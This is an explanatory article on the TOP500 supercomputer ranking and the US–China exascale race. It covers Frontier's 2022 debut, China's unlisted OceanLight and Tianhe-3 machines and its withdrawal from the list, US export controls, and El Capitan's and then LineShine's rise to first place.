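# The TOP500 and the US–China exascale race: Frontier, China's unlisted machines, El Capitan and LineShine

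## How the TOP500 works, and Frontier's debut in 2022

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners or makers submit a result. It has come out every June and November since 1993. A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors, connected by a fast network, that work together on one problem. Governments pay for most of the largest ones and use them for climate models, nuclear weapons research, materials science and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Because the list gives each machine a single number, politicians and newspapers treat it as a scoreboard, especially between the United States and China.

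For most of the past fifteen years the goal was "exascale", a speed of one exaflop/s, or 1,000 petaflop/s, which is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations a second. In June 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to reach that speed. There were already reports of two Chinese machines as fast, but neither was on the list. In June 2026 a Chinese system called LineShine took first place, and it kept the lead in November. It was the first Chinese system to take first place since 2017, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026).

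### A voluntary list with one benchmark

Submitting a machine to the TOP500 is voluntary. An operator or manufacturer fills in a form with the machine's location, processors and memory, runs the benchmark and reports the speed. TOP500 describes its table as covering the systems "known to us", and some owners leave machines out. Microsoft's Eagle ranked fourth in November 2024, but the company has other large clusters it does not submit, according to Data Center Dynamics' *El Capitan named world's most powerful supercomputer*.

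The TOP500's compilers check only the machines submitted to them. Under the current rules in the call for participation (TOP500, 2026), they compare sources, contact a random sample of sites and may verify any result themselves. They exclude machines assembled only to run the benchmark, and they can remove an entry without giving a reason.

A computer's rank depends on one program, High Performance Linpack (HPL). It fills a huge square table of numbers (a matrix) with random values, treats the table as n linear equations in n unknowns, and solves them. It does this by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until the unknowns drop out one by one, a refined form of the method pupils learn for two or three equations. The matrix is dense, meaning that almost no entry is zero, so the program cannot skip any work. Linpack began in 1979 as an appendix to a software manual, with solving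 times for 23 computers. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains that the list's founders chose it because figures existed for almost every machine.

All the arithmetic must be in FP64, a format that uses 64 bits for each number and keeps about 16 decimal digits. Many scientific simulations need that precision. AI training mostly needs only 16 bits or fewer, and chips process these shorter numbers much faster. The FP64 requirement rules out solving the equations in low precision and then refining the answer, as well as emulating FP64 with integer arithmetic. The rules also exclude matrix multiplication methods that use fewer operations than the standard one, because the score assumes the standard number of operations and would be inflated.

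The TOP500 lists two speeds for each machine. The measured speed, Rmax, is the number of operations in the HPL run divided by the time it took, and it alone decides the rank. The peak speed, Rpeak, is a theoretical figure calculated by multiplying operations per clock cycle by clock speed and the number of chips. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* likens it to a speed of light for the machine. HPL gets unusually close to this peak, and TOP500 concedes on its website, in defending its choice of benchmark, that no realistic application reaches a higher share of it.

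Two companion benchmarks fill in some of what HPL leaves out:

- HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves equations whose matrix is nearly all zeros, as in many simulations of fluids or structures. The processors do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so the score depends mainly on memory speed and on communication across the whole machine.
- HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, allows the shortcut that HPL forbids. Goto, Ibeid and colleagues (2026), in *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora*, describe the procedure: the machine does the bulk of the solving in 16- or 32-bit arithmetic, computes the remaining error in FP64, and corrects the answer in repeated steps until it has FP64 accuracy.

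### First place before 2022

Jaguar, an Oak Ridge machine, led the list in June 2010. China took the lead for the first time that November with Tianhe-1A, and Japan's K computer followed in 2011. The United States regained the lead in 2012 with Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and then Titan at Oak Ridge. China's Tianhe-2 and then its Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese-designed processors, led ten lists in a row from June 2013 to November 2017. Summit, also at Oak Ridge, led for the next two years, and Fugaku, at the RIKEN research centre in Kobe, led from June 2020 to November 2021. TaihuLight scored 93 petaflop/s, while Summit eventually reached 149 and Fugaku 442, so by 2021 the fastest listed machine was not quite halfway to an exaflop/s.

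### Frontier's result

The June 2022 list put Frontier at 1.102 exaflop/s, two and a half times Fugaku's speed. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine with AMD chips for about $600 million. *Update on Exascale Systems* (Whitt, 2022) reports that Frontier then had 74 cabinets with 9,408 nodes. Each node is a computer with one ordinary processor (CPU) and four graphics processors (GPUs), for a total of 37,632 GPUs. The GPUs do almost all the arithmetic. They supply over 98% of a node's peak speed, according to *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023), a paper by the AMD engineers who wrote the HPL code used to set the record.

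Electricity had looked like the hardest obstacle. A study for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2008 set a target of 20 megawatts per exaflop/s, and its own draft designs came out at 68 to 155, as the Oak Ridge architecture paper *Frontier* (2023) recounts. Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts during its run, or about 19 per exaflop/s. That is 52.23 gigaflop/s per watt. Fugaku drew 29.9 megawatts for less than half the speed. (Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2022) announced 62.68 gigaflop/s per watt for Frontier, but that figure belongs to a separate one-cabinet test system.)

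### The benchmark in numbers

To clear one column of the matrix, HPL updates every entry in the square that remains, with one multiplication and one subtraction each. The square shrinks from n by n to nothing, and the operations add up to about (2/3)n³. For the 2022 run n was 24,440,832. From that, the size of the job follows:

- Operations: (2/3) × 24,440,832³ ≈ 9.7 × 10^21.
- Time: 9.7 × 10^21 operations at 1.102 × 10^18 a second take about 8,830 seconds, or 2 hours 27 minutes.
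- Memory: n² numbers of 8 bytes each fill about 4.8 petabytes.

The value of n for the debut run is no longer on TOP500's system page, *Frontier*, which keeps only the problem size of the latest run, now 24,837,120. The older figure appears in a forum post from the day of the announcement, *Frontier Supercomputer Achieves Exaflop Performance* (2022). That figure is consistent with the hardware. Each node has 512 gibibytes of GPU memory, and 9,248 nodes took part, so the matrix would have filled about 94% of their GPU memory.

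Operators want n as large as memory allows. The arithmetic grows with the cube of n and the data only with its square, so a bigger problem keeps the chips calculating for more of the time. On Frontier the whole matrix has to sit in GPU memory, because the link to the CPU's memory is too slow to feed the GPUs. Chalmers and colleagues describe four steps that repeat down the diagonal of the matrix:

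1. The CPUs solve a narrow strip of columns and decide how to reorder the rows, which keeps rounding errors small.
2. The processors with that strip send it to the others.
3. All of them swap rows to match.
4. The GPUs update the rest of the matrix, which is nearly all multiplication of large blocks.

Early in a run, the fourth step takes long enough for the other three to run at the same time. Later, the remaining square is so small that the GPUs have to wait for messages, and the speed drops. In AMD's tests on a smaller system with the same nodes, a single node reached 153 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s). Frontier averaged 119 teraflop/s per node in the record run.

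### How Oak Ridge got there

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's own account, *The Journey to Frontier*, reports that the machine was stuck at little more than half its promised speed as the deadline of 13 May 2022 approached. The best run by that date reached 614 petaflop/s, which would have been enough for first place.

Frontier's power draw provided a clue to the problem. Power draw in an HPL run normally jumps at the start and tapers off towards the end, but Frontier's jumped and collapsed every four minutes, and only when all the nodes ran together. Phil Roth, a performance analyst, plotted the message times and found that recipients took longer to process messages from higher-numbered senders. A debug option in a software library, on by default, made each recipient look for the sender by counting up from zero. The delay was too small to notice with a few dozen processors, but with tens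 of thousands it stalled the machine.

The team switched the option off, and at about 3:30 a.m. on 26 May Frontier ran at 939.8 petaflop/s. It then kept crashing, but by that evening runs were lasting two hours before they failed, which is consistent with the 2 hours 27 minutes a full run should have taken. One run finished just after 5 a.m. on 27 May at more than an exaflop/s. TOP500 published the result three days later, so the list's compilers must have accepted it even though it arrived two weeks after the deadline.

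Frontier went from 614 to 1,102 petaflop/s in two weeks on the same hardware, mostly through software work and repairs. A machine's first score can therefore depend as much on how well it has been debugged as on its chips.

### Two peaks and four scores

Oak Ridge announced a peak of 2 exaflop/s for Frontier, while the list showed 1.686. Both figures are valid, but they use different node counts and GPU ratings. Oak Ridge counted all 9,408 nodes, whereas the listed peak covers the 9,248 used in the benchmark run. That explains only about a tenth of the gap, and the rest comes from the GPU ratings. AMD's *Frontier Training Workshop* (2023) rates each GPU at 53 teraflop/s, or 212 per node, which gives 1.99 exaflop/s for 9,408 nodes. The listed peak equals only 182 teraflop/s per node. The Next Platform, a trade publication, calculated from the listed peak that the GPUs ran at about 1.62 gigahertz,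 against a rated 1.7. Based on that arithmetic, it supposed that Oak Ridge had slowed the chips to reduce power use and heat.

Neither peak is a true ceiling. Each GPU has general-purpose vector units rated at 47.9 teraflop/s in FP64, and matrix units rated at twice that. HPL appears to use the matrix units. The AMD engineers' paper describes hardware that speeds up the matrix multiplication HPL relies on, and reports a measured 49 teraflop/s per GPU, which is more than the vector rating or the listed peak allows. The Next Platform thought HPL did not use the matrix units, but the paper is better evidence. Frontier's peak would have been 3.6 exaflop/s if calculated from the matrix rating. Percentages of peak are therefore a poor way to compare machines unless the peaks are based on the same kind of rating.

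Frontier's later entries show the same thing. Oak Ridge reran HPL several times, and each result is still on the TOP500 page. Dividing the listed core count by 944 gives an estimate of how many nodes took part, because each node's 64 CPU cores and 880 GPU compute units are all counted as "cores".

| Lists | HPL (petaflop/s) | Listed peak (petaflop/s) | Nodes, from core count | HPL per node (teraflop/s) | Power (MW) |
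|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and November 2022 | 1,102 | 1,686 | 9,248 | 119 | 21.1 |
| June and November 2023 | 1,194 | 1,680 | 9,216 | 130 | 22.7 |
| June 2024 | 1,206 | 1,715 | 9,216 | 131 | 22.8 |
| From November 2024 | 1,353 | 2,056 | 9,604 | 141 | 24.6 |

(The peak for June 2024 matches all 9,408 nodes, so the core count for that entry may be out of date, and the speed per node nearer 128.)

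Frontier had 74 cabinets in February 2024, according to *Frontier Architecture Overview* (Abraham, 2024), and now has 77, with 9,856 nodes, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier User Guide*. The extra nodes explain only about 4 percentage points of the 23% gain since 2022. The rest came from faster running on each node, which also raised each node's power draw by about 12%. The listed peak rose by more than the added hardware accounts for, to 214 teraflop/s per node, which is AMD's figure of 53 for each of the four GPUs plus 2 for the CPU. Measured against that later rating, the 2022 run reached 56% of peak, rather than the 65% the list implied at the time.

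Frontier's 1.353 exaflop/s result first appeared on the list where El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, took over first place. Frontier still had that score in June 2026.

### In what sense Frontier was first

TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) called Frontier "the first true exascale machine". The word "true" hides two conditions.

"Exascale" here means at least one exaflop/s on HPL, in FP64, on a single system. The FP64 condition matters because Fugaku and Summit had already passed one exaflop/s on HPL-AI, the mixed-precision benchmark now called HPL-MxP. Fugaku had scored about 2 exaflop/s before Frontier appeared with 6.86, and a reader's correction under The Next Platform's article put Summit at 1.41 in 2021. In the announcement of Frontier's result, TOP500 acknowledged that there was reason to call Fugaku an exascale machine too, since its theoretical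 peak exceeded one exaflop/s. That peak must be for lower precision, because Fugaku's listed FP64 peak is 537 petaflop/s.

HPL is a fair but incomplete standard for a machine meant for simulation. Frontier had no HPCG result at its debut, and when it received one in November 2022, it placed second to Fugaku. TOP500 lists Frontier's score as 14.05 petaflop/s and Fugaku's as 16.0, though Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Charting the New Frontier* (2022) gave Frontier's as 16. Frontier's HPCG speed is about 1.3% of its 2022 HPL speed, compared with 3.6% for Fugaku. The older Japanese machine could still be faster for code that spends its time waiting on memory. Scott Atchley, the Frontier project's chief technical officer, said in the Oak Ridge account that HPL is excellent for exercising a machine and finding faulty parts, but does not necessarily measure the science the machine can do.

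The other condition is that the machine be listed. TOP500 could compare Frontier only with systems whose operators had submitted a score, and the two machines China had reportedly been running since 2021 were not among them.

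## China's withdrawal from the list and its unlisted exascale machines

China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500 in 2019, two years before it reportedly had an exascale machine. Chinese organisations kept listing smaller systems for several years, so accounts of the withdrawal date it anywhere from 2017 to 2023, depending on which stage they refer to.

### Dating the withdrawal

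In November 2017, China overtook the United States in the number of listed systems, by 202 to 143, and its TaihuLight was still in first place, as Feldman reported in *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List* (2017). China's total rose from 219 in June 2019 to 227 that November, according to TOP500 (2019).

By then China was apparently already holding back its best machines. In June 2019 the South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'* cited unnamed people who said that Chinese decision makers had kept new Sugon supercomputers off that month's list. Sugon (Shuguang in Chinese) is a server company backed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The machines were at the academy's computer centre in Beijing and could reportedly exceed 200 petaflop/s, while Summit led the list with 148.6.

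In 2021, the trade publication HPCwire gave a second account. It reported that two Chinese systems had been provisionally submitted to the TOP500 in 2019, with scores of about 260 and 315 petaflop/s, and that their owners withdrew them before publication. DatacenterDynamics, which relayed the claim, noted that either would have ranked first. The two accounts may concern the same machines. Both are press reports without a published benchmark result, but they agree on the year and roughly on the size.

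No new Chinese flagship appeared on the list for the next seven years. In June 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that research institutions had "halted indefinitely" their submissions (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). China still had 173 systems on that month's list, more than any other country.

Most of those were not research machines. The Next Platform complained in 2023 that the middle of the list is dominated by cloud and telecoms companies' clusters, divided into pieces large enough to rank. An old system stays on the list until faster ones push it off, so the Chinese total fell slowly. The biggest drops came in 2023, from 162 to 134 in June, according to TOP500's *Frontier Remains Sole Exaflop Machine and Retains Top Spot*, and to 104 in November, according to TechPowerUp (2023). China reported no new machines in June 2024, according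 to TOP500's *Frontier Keeps Top Spot, Aurora Officially Becomes Second Exascale Machine*. It added none to the next two lists either.

TechSpot's *China built world most powerful supercomputer using Huawei* dates China's absence from the TOP500 to 2023, and The Express Tribune (2026) called LineShine China's first listing in three years. That date is roughly right for new Chinese systems of any size, but new flagships stopped appearing four years earlier, in 2019.

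### The Entity List

Over the same period the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the organisations that build and run these machines. Its Entity List names organisations to which exporters may send US technology only with a licence, and for most of the Chinese supercomputing entries the department's policy is to presume that it will refuse one. It gave its reasons each time:

- In February 2015 it listed the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which built the Tianhe machines. NUDT had used American processors and boards in supercomputers "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019).
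- In June 2019 it added Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and three chip companies tied to Sugon by ownership. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. The notice named Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three leaders of China's exascale programme.
- In April 2021 it added seven more: the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) said that they had bought American goods for work supporting the Chinese military, its modernisation or weapons of mass destruction.
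- In March 2025 it added four manufacturers for their part in developing Chinese exascale supercomputers, and because they had supplied Sugon, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) explains. For these four the rule also covers some goods made outside the United States.

The order of events matters for any explanation of the silence:

| Date | Chinese systems on the list | Flagship machines | US action |
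|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | | | NUDT listed |
| June 2016 | | TaihuLight submitted, takes first place | |
| November 2017 | 202 | TaihuLight's last list in first place | |
| Mid-June 2019 | 219 | Sugon machines reportedly withheld | |
| 24 June 2019 | | | Sugon and four others listed |
| November 2019 | 227 | | |
| March 2021 | | Exascale HPL runs reported | |
| April 2021 | | | Seven more listed |
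| June 2022 | 173 | Frontier takes first place | |
| June 2023 | 134 | | |
| June 2024 | 80 | | |
| November 2024 | 63 | | |
| March 2025 | | | Four Sugon suppliers listed |
| June 2025 | 46 | | |

China still submitted TaihuLight a year after the 2015 listing. In both 2019 and 2021, the reported decision to keep quiet came before the new restrictions, though only by weeks.

### Sunway OceanLight

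OceanLight, also spelled Oceanlite, is the successor to TaihuLight. In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that the machine had run HPL that March at 1.05 exaflop/s, with a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s and a power draw of 35 megawatts. Its source was an anonymous person in the United States with knowledge of Chinese supercomputing. That November, the site said it had first heard of the results in April from a contact at a Chinese facility, who was unhappy that so much engineering would go unrecognised abroad. The report therefore probably had at least two sources.

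David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave the same two speeds in November 2021 at SC21, the main American supercomputing conference. He spoke a few weeks after the article appeared and may have drawn on the same sources or on the article itself. According to DatacenterDynamics, HPCwire said several sources had confirmed his main points.

The best evidence comes from the machine's users. A team from Wuxi, Tsinghua University and a Shanghai quantum research centre won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific work on supercomputers, for a paper on simulating a random quantum circuit, a task Google had used to demonstrate its Sycamore quantum processor. The program ran on about 41.9 million Sunway cores at 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, or 4.4 exaflop/s with a mixture of 32- and 16-bit. According to Slashdot's *How China Built an Exascale Supercomputer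 Out of Old 14nm Tech*, a second paper describes an AI model, BaGuaLu, that ran on more than 37 million cores.

Neither paper gives an HPL score, and 1.2 exaflop/s in FP32 does not show that the machine can do one exaflop/s in FP64. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* gave the FP32 figure as a reason to doubt that OceanLight had reached 1.05 exaflop/s in FP64, since FP32 numbers are half as long and the FP32 speed should have been much higher.

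The chip's specifications mostly answer this. Each node has one 390-core processor, so 41.9 million cores means about 107,500 nodes. Published descriptions of the chip rate it at roughly 14 teraflop/s in FP64, which gives:

- Peak speed in FP64: 107,500 × 14 teraflop/s ≈ 1.5 exaflop/s.
- Share of that peak needed for the reported HPL score: 1.05 / 1.5 ≈ 70%.
- Share of the FP32 peak reached in the quantum simulation: about 80% if the chip is no faster in FP32 than in FP64, and about 40% if it is twice as fast. The descriptions disagree on which is right.

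Even 40% would be good for a real scientific program, which nearly always reaches a smaller share of peak than HPL does. The reported HPL score is therefore well within what the hardware could do. It is 81% of the leaked peak of 1.3 exaflop/s, close to Fugaku's 82%, although a reader of The Next Platform thought it suspiciously high. A lower clock speed or nodes left out of the run could explain the gap between the leaked peak and the calculated one.

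Tom's Hardware also doubted that China could build an exascale machine with acceptable power use. At 35 megawatts, OceanLight would deliver 30 gigaflop/s per watt, a little under three-fifths of Frontier's efficiency. Running it would be expensive, but a government could pay for it. Thirty gigaflop/s per watt is also exactly the minimum that Chinese planners had set for their exascale machines, according to TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*. The engineers may have hit their target, or someone may have calculated the power figure from it.

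The same plans called for one exaflop/s of peak speed and set no HPL requirement, so a Chinese official who called a machine "exascale" might have been using a lower standard than the TOP500's, which is based on HPL. OceanLight's published specifications are enough to meet the Chinese target. It probably also exceeded one exaflop/s on HPL, but the evidence for that is still a leaked number.

### Tianhe-3

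The evidence for Tianhe-3, NUDT's successor to Tianhe-2, is weaker. The Next Platform's source said the machine had also run HPL in March 2021, with a peak of 1.3 exaflop/s and enough sustained speed to count as exascale, but did not give an exact score or any power figure. A month after that report, Kahaner put the machine at 1.3 exaflop/s on HPL and 1.7 at peak. He said of the first Linpack run, "We were just told the day before yesterday".

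If that was the first run, there cannot have been one in March. According to DatacenterDynamics, workers finished the machine only at the end of October, so the earlier report would have described an incomplete system, which would also explain the higher speed in the later one. But both accounts are second-hand, and 1.3 exaflops is the peak speed in one and the measured speed in the other, so one of them may have confused the two.

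Tom's Hardware puts Tianhe-3 in Guangzhou, but FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* puts it in Tianjin. Tianjin is more likely, since the South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the Tianjin centre was due to get an exascale machine in 2021.

Tianhe-3's design is credible. It pairs Arm-based Phytium processors with an updated version of the Matrix accelerator used in Tianhe-2A, the upgraded Tianhe-2. Tom's Hardware described the new accelerator as meant for work that does not always need FP64, but the earlier version helped Tianhe-2A reach 61.4 petaflop/s on HPL, which requires FP64. A large Tianhe-3 probably exists, but the claim that it reached 1.3 exaflop/s on HPL is much less certain than the equivalent claim for OceanLight.

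### The Sugon machine for Shenzhen

The third machine was to be the fastest, at two exaflop/s, and was due to open at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen in 2022. Sugon planned to build it with processors from Hygon, which licensed the design from AMD through a joint venture. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* had warned that an American licensing ban would make this plan unworkable, and in June 2019 the United States added both the joint venture and Hygon to its Entity List.

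Depei Qian of Beihang University said in 2021 that Sugon would switch to a new version of the processor and add an accelerator of Hygon's own. Kahaner doubted that Sugon could do this soon and expected a delay. No HPL figure for the machine has been published or leaked. The Commerce Department's 2025 notice suggests that the department believed Sugon's suppliers were still involved in exascale work, but it does not mention a finished system.

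The Shenzhen centre eventually got an exascale machine, LineShine. LineShine's builder is the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the 2021 notice lists as another name for the centre itself. The machine uses processors of a different, custom design.

### Jack Dongarra and China's own list

Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist and co-founder of the TOP500, is the best-known source on the unlisted machines. In 2022 he said, "We know they exist", as Chik reported in *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, and pointed to published research that had used them. In 2023, after a workshop in Beijing, he thought three might be running. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese "have machines that are faster" than Frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*.

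Dongarra's statements are good evidence that the machines exist, but weaker evidence of how fast they are. In the 2023 interview, he also said "They have not run the benchmarks", according to Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, which contradicts the reports of HPL runs in 2021. He may not have known of those runs. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) suggests that Chinese national laboratories may run HPL when they test a new machine without sharing the result. Either way, he inferred his comparison with Frontier from papers and conversations.

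The leaked figures support Dongarra only in part. OceanLight's 1.05 exaflop/s is below every score Frontier has had. Tianhe-3's 1.3 would have beaten Frontier's 1.206 when he spoke, but not the 1.353 that Frontier reached four months later. OceanLight's 39 million cores, which some American experts also pointed to, are weak evidence. That is more than four times Frontier's count, but most of Frontier's listed "cores" are GPU compute units, which each do far more work than an OceanLight core.

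According to Tom's Hardware, China's domestic ranking, the HPC Top 100, lists its top entry and several others without naming the machine or its operator, and Dongarra believes that the ranking omits some of the fastest systems. The absence of the names OceanLight and Tianhe-3 is therefore weak evidence that those machines do not exist.

Forecasts from this period have proved inaccurate. The source who told The Next Platform about the two HPL runs also described a Chinese programme to build a 20-exaflop/s machine by 2025. No machine near that speed has appeared, and LineShine, which came a year after that date, is about a ninth as fast on HPL. Others expected China to have ten exascale machines by 2025. The public evidence supports two by that date, and the evidence for one of them is weak. More could exist in secret, but OceanLight and Tianhe-3 both became known within months through leaks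 and papers, and eight others would have had to be much better hidden.

### Why China kept quiet

The usual explanation is fear of further sanctions. The Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, wrote in June 2022 that companies which excel on the TOP500 "may be blacklisted by the US", as the South China Morning Post reported. Dongarra also argued in 2023 that a Chinese machine in first place would make news and might provoke Washington into tighter controls.

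The dates fit this explanation if China feared what might come next. In June 2019 it was in a trade dispute with the United States, and the two presidents were due to meet within days. Sources told the South China Morning Post that Beijing did not want to inflame the dispute. The Commerce Department still added Sugon to its Entity List that week. Its notices cite military uses and purchases of American parts, not rankings, so staying off the TOP500 offered little protection.

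By April 2021 the main builders were already on the Entity List and had less to lose, but their suppliers still had a lot to lose. A TOP500 entry describes the processor, which raises the question of who manufactured it. *Who is the strongest computer in the world* (2022) noted that the industry was asking whether Chinese supercomputers contained chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The 2025 listing of Sugon's suppliers shows that it was reasonable to worry about exposing suppliers.

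Dongarra also told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues were not permitted to submit to the list. This doesn't explain why they were barred, but it suggests that the decision came from above the laboratories. Other testimony supports that. Dongarra found the scientists "quite proud" of their machines, and The Next Platform's Chinese contact resented the secrecy.

People close to the matter gave The Next Platform another theory, that China withheld OceanLight because it expected Frontier to overtake it. Frontier was due on the November 2021 list, so OceanLight might have led for only six months. Frontier was late, and China gave up a full year in first place. The theory fits 2021 well, and it also fits 2026, when China came back with a machine that beat the leader by a fifth. It does not explain 2019, when a machine at 315 petaflop/s would have been twice as fast as Summit and led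 until Fugaku arrived a year later.

Military secrecy only partly explains China's withdrawal from the list. NUDT is a military university and the Wuxi institute belonged to the army, so some of the work on these machines is surely secret. But NUDT listed Tianhe-2 in 2013 and the Sunway developers listed TaihuLight in 2016, with full specifications. The United States also lists El Capitan, which belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory. An HPL score reveals little about what a machine is used for, and OceanLight's users published its core count and chip design even though the machine was unlisted.

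The record best fits a political decision in 2019 to avoid provoking Washington, which China later kept in force to protect suppliers. Unlike the other explanations, this one also accounts for why China let its companies keep submitting commercial clusters while it held back the machines that would have made headlines. China has since listed LineShine, but TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) records no other big new Chinese system on the November 2026 list, and OceanLight and Tianhe-3 remain unlisted.

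## El Capitan displaces Frontier, and LineShine displaces El Capitan

While China kept its fastest machines off the TOP500, Frontier led five lists in a row. El Capitan, another American machine, displaced it in November 2024 and led three lists. LineShine then took first place in June 2026 with a score about a fifth higher than El Capitan's.

### El Capitan

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is mainly for nuclear weapons research. The United States ended underground nuclear tests in 1992, and since 1995 it has run a programme to keep its warheads safe and reliable without exploding any. The programme relies heavily on simulation. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency in charge of the stockpile, expects El Capitan to run those simulations in finer detail than earlier machines could (NNSA, 2024). The laboratory called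 it the first exascale system dedicated to national security (LLNL, 2024).

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built both Frontier and El Capitan with AMD chips. In Frontier, the CPU and GPUs are separate and have their own memory. But El Capitan's MI300A chip combines CPU cores, a GPU and one shared pool of fast memory in a single package, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026) explains. The CPU cores and the GPU can therefore work on the same data without copying it.

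El Capitan's first score was 1.742 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind*. That was 29% more than Frontier's 1.353, a new score from Oak Ridge's rerun of the benchmark. The gap would have been 44% without the rerun.

Livermore later reran HPL too, and El Capitan's score rose 3.8% to 1.809 exaflop/s, as TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* reported in November 2025. Most of the gain came from using more chips. Each MI300A counts as 252 cores (24 CPU cores and 228 GPU compute units), so based on the core counts, the first run used 43,808 chips and the second used 45,000, an increase of 2.7%.

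Two other listed machines had reached an exaflop/s by then. Aurora, an Intel system at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, scored 1.012 exaflop/s. JUPITER Booster, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, scored 1.000 in November 2025 and became the first listed exascale machine outside the United States.

### LineShine's result

LineShine was the fifth. The June standings below are from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and the order was the same in November. The share of peak and the efficiency of Aurora and JUPITER are calculated from the listed figures.

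| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | Listed peak (petaflop/s) | Share of peak | Power (MW) | Gigaflop/s per watt | HPCG (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% | 42.2 | 52.1 | 22.00 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% | 29.7 | 60.9 | 17.41 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% | 24.6 | 55.0 | 14.05 |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% | 38.7 | 26.2 | 5.61 |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% | 15.8 | 63.3 | none submitted |

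Development of LineShine's hardware started in 2023, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, which TOP500 co-founder Dongarra (2026) published on the day of the June list. The TOP500 lists 2025 as the year of installation and 37,647,359 as the number of equations in the benchmark run. The run therefore took about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at LineShine's speed. The matrix would have filled 11.3 petabytes, more than twice as much as Frontier's in 2022.

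### How it works without GPUs

LineShine does all its arithmetic on 45,360 LX2 processors, two per node, with 13,789,440 cores in total and no separate accelerators. These processors have much in common with GPUs, although the Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it’s China, not the U.S* (2026) described them as conventional computer chips.

Each LX2 consists of two pieces of silicon with 152 working cores apiece. The cores use the Arm instruction set, as most phone processors do, and each has a matrix unit. Dongarra gives the chip's FP64 peak as 60.3 teraflop/s, which at its clock speed of 1.55 gigahertz is 128 operations per core per clock cycle. A matrix unit can do that many by multiplying each of eight numbers from a column by each of eight from a row and adding each of the 64 products to a running total. HPL consists almost entirely of this kind of multiplication. GPUs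 have similar units, but LineShine's are inside the CPU cores, so a program does not have to send its data to another chip.

Matrix units are only useful if data reaches them fast enough. Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of fast memory inside its package, which delivers about 4 terabytes a second, and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory outside it. A dedicated circuit moves data between the two. The benchmark matrix was more than seven times the size of the fast memory, so most of it must have been in the ordinary memory, with blocks moving into the fast memory as the cores needed them. This works for HPL because it uses each block many times after loading it.

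The network, LingQi, is also a Chinese design. It gives each node 1.6 terabits a second of bandwidth through four layers of switches, only one of which uses optical links. The switches form two side-by-side "fat trees", a layout that offers many parallel routes between distant nodes.

### LineShine and El Capitan compared

LineShine won with a slightly lower theoretical peak than El Capitan. The two machines also used almost the same number of chips, with nearly the same listed peak per chip:

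| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the HPL run | 45,360 | 45,000 |
| Listed peak per chip (teraflop/s) | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| HPL speed per chip (teraflop/s) | 48.5 | 40.2 |
| Machine's power divided by chips (watts) | 931 | 660 |

LineShine leads only because it sustains 80% of its peak, against 64% for El Capitan. (Dongarra's report gives 66% for El Capitan, calculated from a lower peak than the one now listed.) The CPU-only design cannot fully explain the difference, because JUPITER reaches 82% with Nvidia GPUs. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory, more than twice as much as El Capitan, which leaves room for a larger and therefore more efficient HPL run. LineShine also uses far more electricity per chip. A chip with a tight power limit often has to run below its rated clock speed, which may lower El Capitan's efficiency.

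The two peaks are also calculated differently. LineShine's is based on the speed of its matrix units. El Capitan's, per MI300A chip, is close to the 61.3 teraflop/s that AMD quotes for the vector units, which is half its figure for the matrix units. El Capitan reached about a third of its peak if that is also based on matrix units. As with Frontier, the difference makes the percentages less comparable but does not affect the measured speeds.

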